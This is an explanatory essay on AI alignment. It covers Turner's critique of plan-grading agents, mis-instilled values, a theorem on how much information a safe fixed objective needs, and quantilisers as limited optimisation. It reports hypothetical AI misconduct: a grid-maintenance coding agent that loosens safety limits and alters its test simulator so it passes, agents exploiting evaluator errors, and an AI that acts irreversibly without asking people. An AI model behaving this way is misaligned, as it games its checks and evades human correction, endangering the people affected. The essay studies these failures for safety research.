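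This loop looks a lot like the design it is meant to replace, because it also moves towards higher scores from a fixed function. Examining few plans protects it less than it seems to, since forty rounds with five options each involve only 200 evaluations but can lead to any of 5⁴⁰ plans, or about 10²⁸. Each round also favours changes that the agent overrates, so errors can build up as they did in step-by-step searches for mathematical solutions. In Turner's account, the protection has to come from the part that proposes changes, which must avoid plans that would mislead the agent. He describes the code as preliminary and says it leaves a lot out.

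### Instilling the wrong value

Turner's comparison assumes that developers gave the agent the value they wanted. Training might instead reward the agent for producing clear, glittering stones, some of which are quartz. The agent could then value clear stones in general and fill its factories with quartz. Turner's account tolerates a missing tendency well, but this agent has an extra one that leads it to make the wrong stones.

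Turner quotes a correspondent who makes this objection in general terms. The correspondent argues that an agent sees no errors in its own values, but from a person's point of view it is searching for plans that score well by those values and badly by human ones. Turner replies that a difference in values doesn't have to involve such a search. For example, a child who likes mocha isn't looking for ways to diverge from a parent who likes latte. He accepts that an AI devoted to paperclips would pursue plans that are bad for people who care about love, but he attributes that to competition for resources.

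The reply is right that the agent in the quartz example has no interest in the gap between its values and ours. But it can exploit the gap without that interest, because a strong search finds the plan that the agent's own values rate highest. If quartz is easier to make than diamond, that plan is to build a quartz factory.

According to a comment on the essay *agi will have learnt utility functions*, such a failure would probably involve an agent competently pursuing something nobody intended, rather than becoming confused or acting at random. This would happen when a planner pushes a learned utility function beyond the cases it was trained on.

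### Whether capable agents can do without an explicit goal

A comment under Turner's essay argues that learned tendencies are only a stage. Suppose the hard-working boy has to study remotely on a tropical island with a grandmother who bakes cakes and never disciplines him. Few of the tendencies he developed in a classroom apply there, and he will waste his first weeks if he can only wait for new ones to form. Taking "working hard" as an explicit goal would let him predict what will distract him and plan around it from the first day.

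According to this reply, highly capable agents will do the same with all their values by studying their own tendencies, working out what each one is for, and combining the results into a single utility function that they can maximise. This function may have surprising implications. For example, someone with separate aversions to killing and to unhappiness might merge them into a theory that permits killing for the general good.

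Another commenter doubted both steps, arguing that an explicit goal affects behaviour only because existing tendencies make the agent adopt it and keep it in mind, so those tendencies still determine what the agent does. Few thoughtful adults abandon their early aversion to killing, because their present values lead them to keep it. This evidence comes from people, who have limited ability to rewrite themselves and live among others who would object.

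There is also a practical argument for working on evaluators. Comparing predicted outcomes is one of the few known ways to find a plan that nobody has demonstrated. Developers will use it if it works, and one who gives it up may lose to a competitor who doesn't. Turner's agent also plans, which weakens this as an objection to him. He objects to making the rating the goal, and to treating a search over all possible plans as the ideal. But he offers no tested way to produce the agent he describes. He suggests rewarding a pretrained model when it collects diamonds, and says that this leaves open questions.

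### Evaluators that learn

Another response is that the argument works best against a simple evaluator that never changes. An evaluator could combine a billion learned patterns, so that losing a few would hardly matter. It could penalise a plan for seeming underhand as well as for its bad results, and people could correct it when it failed. Similarly, grant-giving organisations know that some applicants write to impress the assessors, and they improve their procedures in response.

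This helps less if the search can reach a bad plan before anyone corrects the evaluator. In Atari games, corrections every few hours were enough. A billion patterns can also share the same mistake, as the members of reward-model ensembles did, and an agent that understands the evaluator can look for plans that exploit all the patterns at once.

Turner quotes Vivek Hebbar's suggestion for how an evaluator could account for its own mistakes. Suppose the evaluator tries to approximate some ideal standard. Asked to rate the plan "search as widely as possible for whatever I rate highest", it could predict that such a search would find its mistakes, and give the plan a low rating. The agent would then not carry out the search. Turner doesn't think people have such an ideal standard inside them, but the suggestion doesn't require them to. The agent does have to consult the evaluator about how to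 search before it starts searching.

If an evaluator can learn, the agent may also prefer that it doesn't. A comment on *Finding Goals in the World Model* gives an example, adapted here with slightly different numbers. An AI is considering an irreversible change to people's lives. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that they want the change and a 40 per cent chance that they don't. The change is worth 100 points if they want it and −100 if they don't, and doing nothing is worth zero. The AI could also ask them first without losing any points.

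Suppose an AI is considering a change that has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 100 points and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −100. It can act at once, or ask people first and make the change only if they approve. If it understands that their answer will show the change's real value, it scores asking at 0.6 × 100 = 60 points and acting at once at 60 − 40 = 20. If it instead scores every future with its present estimate, it values the change at 20 points whatever people say. Asking leads to the change only 60 per cent of the time, so the AI scores asking at 0.6 × 20 = 12 points and acts without asking. To avoid this, the planner has to treat its evaluator as evidence about what people want rather than as the definition of it.

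### What depends on the agent's motive

The table separates two ways in which a plan can get a higher score than it deserves.

| Source of the inflated score | Agent that wants high ratings | Agent that values diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong prediction of what the plan will do | Gains from the error | Loses by the error and has a reason to check |
| A wrong idea of what counts as a diamond | Gains from the error | Also gains, by its own standard |

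Turner's argument is strong for the first row. Of two agents with the same evaluator and world model, only one would have a reason to investigate a suspiciously good forecast. This difference mostly disappears in the second row.

Failure also doesn't require a motive. Best-of-n has no aims, yet with enough samples it picked answers that scored badly under its gold model. The action selector in *Finding Goals in the World Model* is a fixed search procedure. If it scans 10²⁰ plans and takes the top one, it will select for wrong predictions, however good the utility function is. An agent that valued diamonds rather than ratings would have the same problem if it searched that widely, while an agent that cared only about ratings would seldom do much harm if it compared three ordinary plans. Turner's case therefore rests on two claims, that the agent values the right thing and that it limits its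 own search sensibly, and it depends heavily on the second.

An agent that wants high ratings has a reason to look for plans its evaluator misjudges, just as the program trained to beat KataGo looked for positions that KataGo misjudged. But an agent with good intentions can still make mistakes, as KataGo did in those positions even though it was trained only to win.

### How much information a safe objective needs

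*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) analyses what an agent does without considering its motives. In the paper's model, the agent knows exactly how its environment works and follows the policy with the highest average proxy score. It therefore cannot make wrong predictions, so any failure is of the kind in the second row of the table.

The proxy is a fixed "consequentialist" objective, meaning that it scores outcomes regardless of how they came about and that the designer chooses it before the agent learns about its environment. An outcome can be a whole history of observations, so the definition includes a preference model that scores trajectories. It excludes training an agent to imitate people's actions or training it on an overseer's approval of individual steps, as in MONA.

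Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance:

- The *contemporary value* is the best average true score from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of what the designer wants. A humanoid robot run by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
- The *primordial value* is the best average true score when a highly capable agent maximises a proxy chosen in the same ignorance. A superintelligent robot might rearrange the world to suit an untrained network's preferences among camera images.

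The primordial value is assumed to be near zero and the contemporary value much higher. A catastrophe is an average true score below some threshold between the two. If the threshold is the contemporary value, a catastrophe means doing worse than an agent that knows nothing.

One example is a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid. The proxy counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, and a disastrous blackout becomes much more likely. An agent that made random changes would be unlikely to get any accepted. A designer could correct this proxy once the exploit was known, but there are too many possible exploits to exclude in advance.

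The theorem gives the least information about the true score that a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) · [V log₂(V/v) + (1−V) log₂((1−V)/(1−v))]

V is the safety threshold. The smaller number v is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true scores behind it. The last quantity, p, measures how attainable outcomes are. For each outcome, we average the highest probability with which any policy could bring it about over the environments the agent might face. The largest of these averages is p.

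The result has two main conditions. The true scores of different outcomes must be independent draws from one distribution, and knowing which outcomes an agent can bring about must not help predict which of them are wanted.

### Why the number becomes so large

A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose one in a million outcomes is safe, with a true score of 1, and the rest are unsafe, with a true score of 0. Each outcome is attainable with probability p, independently of the others.

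Suppose the outcomes are sorted at random into 1/p boxes. The environment determines which box the agent can reach, and the agent picks the outcome in that box with the highest proxy score. The designer doesn't know in advance which box it will be, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in nearly all of them.

An uninformed proxy would rank a safe outcome highest in one box in a million. Raising that share to V takes at least the number of bits in the square brackets for each box, because the scores are independent and information about one box doesn't help with another.

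If uninformed policies are safe 90 per cent of the time, matching them takes about 17.5 bits per box. With p at one in a billion, the total is 17.5 billion bits. A comparison between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so at least 17.5 billion comparisons are needed. At four seconds each, they would take one person about 2,200 years of unbroken work.

The same amount of information fits into about two gigabytes, however, and language models learn from far more text than that. Comparisons are therefore not the only source of information about what a designer wants, though nobody knows how much of the text bears on it. Marklund and colleagues argue that the real requirement is far larger. For the coding agent, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula counts the bits needed to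 find some safe outcome, which is similar to the number needed to describe a particular one in full only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

### The assumption that outcomes teach nothing about one another

The most contestable condition is that the scores are independent. Under this condition, an agent that learns one outcome is terrible learns nothing about an almost identical one. Preference models are useful because they can generalise between similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and prove a second version of the theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups. Every outcome in a group has the same true score, and the scores of different groups are independent. The bound keeps its form, but p now measures how easily an agent can reach a group.

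They argue that p would still be tiny. If similar outcomes are attainable in exactly the same environments, a group of them is no easier to reach than any one of its members.

The result depends almost entirely on that step. Suppose instead that each group contains a billion outcomes, each independently attainable with probability one in a billion. The agent can then reach a given group 63 per cent of the time. In the simple case, the information needed falls from 17.5 billion bits to about 28.

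Real outcomes lie between these extremes. Broad groups such as "the grid runs normally" seem attainable in most environments, which favours the smaller figure. But people's preferences also vary within such a group, and a strong optimiser may find outcomes that belong to no familiar group. The theorem shows how a fixed objective can fail even with perfect prediction, but it doesn't yet establish that the preference models people train fail in this way.

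The theorem matters to the dispute about plan-grading agents because it applies whether the agent maximises a fixed evaluator or a fixed value over outcomes. Turner could reply that his agent doesn't maximise its values in this sense. The commenter who expected mature agents to settle on a single utility function would say that Turner's agent eventually will.

### Better results from less optimisation

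A further, more hopeful theorem concerns an agent under the same kind of KL penalty as in RLHF, but with the best uninformed policies as its starting point. A higher optimisation pressure, λ, lets the agent move further from those policies. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the designer can supply, some proxy and some positive λ give an average true score above the contemporary value, provided only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. They call this "Goldilocks' Law", because the pressure must be high enough to achieve something but low enough to avoid catastrophe.

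In the proof, the proxy is η times the true score plus independent noise, and a small enough η makes it as uninformative as required. As λ rises from zero, the true score initially rises at a rate of η times its variance among the base policies, which is positive whenever the policies' true scores differ.

The gain may be very small. With η at 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.3 in the true scores, the rate is 0.0009 points per unit of λ. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable proxy and pressure exist. It doesn't give a designer with a particular preference model a way to find the right pressure, or to recognise when the pressure is too high.

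### Sampling from the best ordinary plans

Marklund and colleagues cite earlier work on limited optimisation, including the quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution of ordinary plans, such as those people might follow. It ranks them by proxy score and draws at random from the best fraction q. At q = 1 per cent, it picks one of the top 1 per cent of ordinary plans instead of the highest-scoring plan it can find.

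Quantilising gives a guarantee that needs no knowledge of the proxy's errors. Drawing only from the best fraction q multiplies the probability of any plan by at most 1/q, so the expected amount of any harm is at most 1/q times its level under the base distribution. If one ordinary plan in a million leads to disaster, a quantiliser with q = 1 per cent chooses such a plan at most once in 10,000 draws, even if the proxy scores disastrous plans highest. The same limit on each plan's probability also prevents the failure that a KL penalty allows when errors are heavy-tailed.

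Best-of-n is a rough version of the same idea, and best-of-100 has the same limit on harm as a quantiliser at 1 per cent.

The drawback is that the agent gives up the best plans. The table is based on the assumptions that proxy scores are normally distributed over ordinary plans and that one ordinary plan in a million is disastrous.

| Fraction q | Average proxy score (standard deviations above ordinary) | Highest possible rate of disaster |
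|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 4.0 | 1 in 100 |

Each tenfold increase in the possible rate of disaster brings a smaller improvement than the last. A plan for something no one has done before may also be so rare among ordinary plans that the agent would not select it at any acceptable q.

A developer who knows how accurate the proxy is can use this to choose q. Suppose the proxy overrates ordinary plans by an average of ε, counting underrated plans as zero. The average overestimate among selected plans is then at most ε/q. If ε is 0.01 standard deviations, the guaranteed average true score is the average proxy score minus 0.01/q. This guaranteed score is about 1.7 at q = 10 per cent, 1.9 at 3 per cent and 1.7 again at 1 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, the possible error is larger than the average proxy score, so no positive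 score is guaranteed. A better proxy would justify a smaller q.

### Where the ordinary plans come from

The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution, which is hard to trust for long plans. Choosing uniformly among all action sequences doesn't work, because almost all of them are meaningless and the useful ones are far rarer than one in a hundred. The natural substitute is a model that imitates people.

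Such a model produces a plan one step at a time, and its errors multiply. If it is 5 per cent too likely to take each of 100 steps towards a disaster, it is about 130 times too likely to complete the sequence. If people would follow that plan once in a million times, the model produces it about once in 7,600. A quantiliser that samples from the top 1 per cent of plans could then select it up to 1.3 per cent of the time.

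The base rate is also hard to check. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one plan in a million is disastrous, someone would have to watch about three million plans run to completion without a disaster. That is feasible for short tasks in a simulator but hardly feasible for plans that take months. Even an accurate record of what people do may mislead, because an action can be safe when a person takes it and dangerous when a fast, widely copied program does.

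The limit also has to cover the whole plan. An agent that chose from the top 1 per cent at each of 20 steps could make a sequence up to 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, times more likely than it was before selection, so the limit would give no protection. To keep the overall factor at 100, the agent would have to choose from the top 79 per cent at each step, which would barely narrow its options. Sampling complete plans avoids this problem, but it takes more computation and gives the agent less chance to respond to events.

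The risk also adds up with repeated use. An agent that carries out 1,000 separate plans, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, has nearly a 10 per cent chance of causing at least one disaster. One of the high-scoring plans may also be to write a new program that maximises the score without any limit. The guarantee protects against that plan only to the extent that ordinary people would rarely have followed it.
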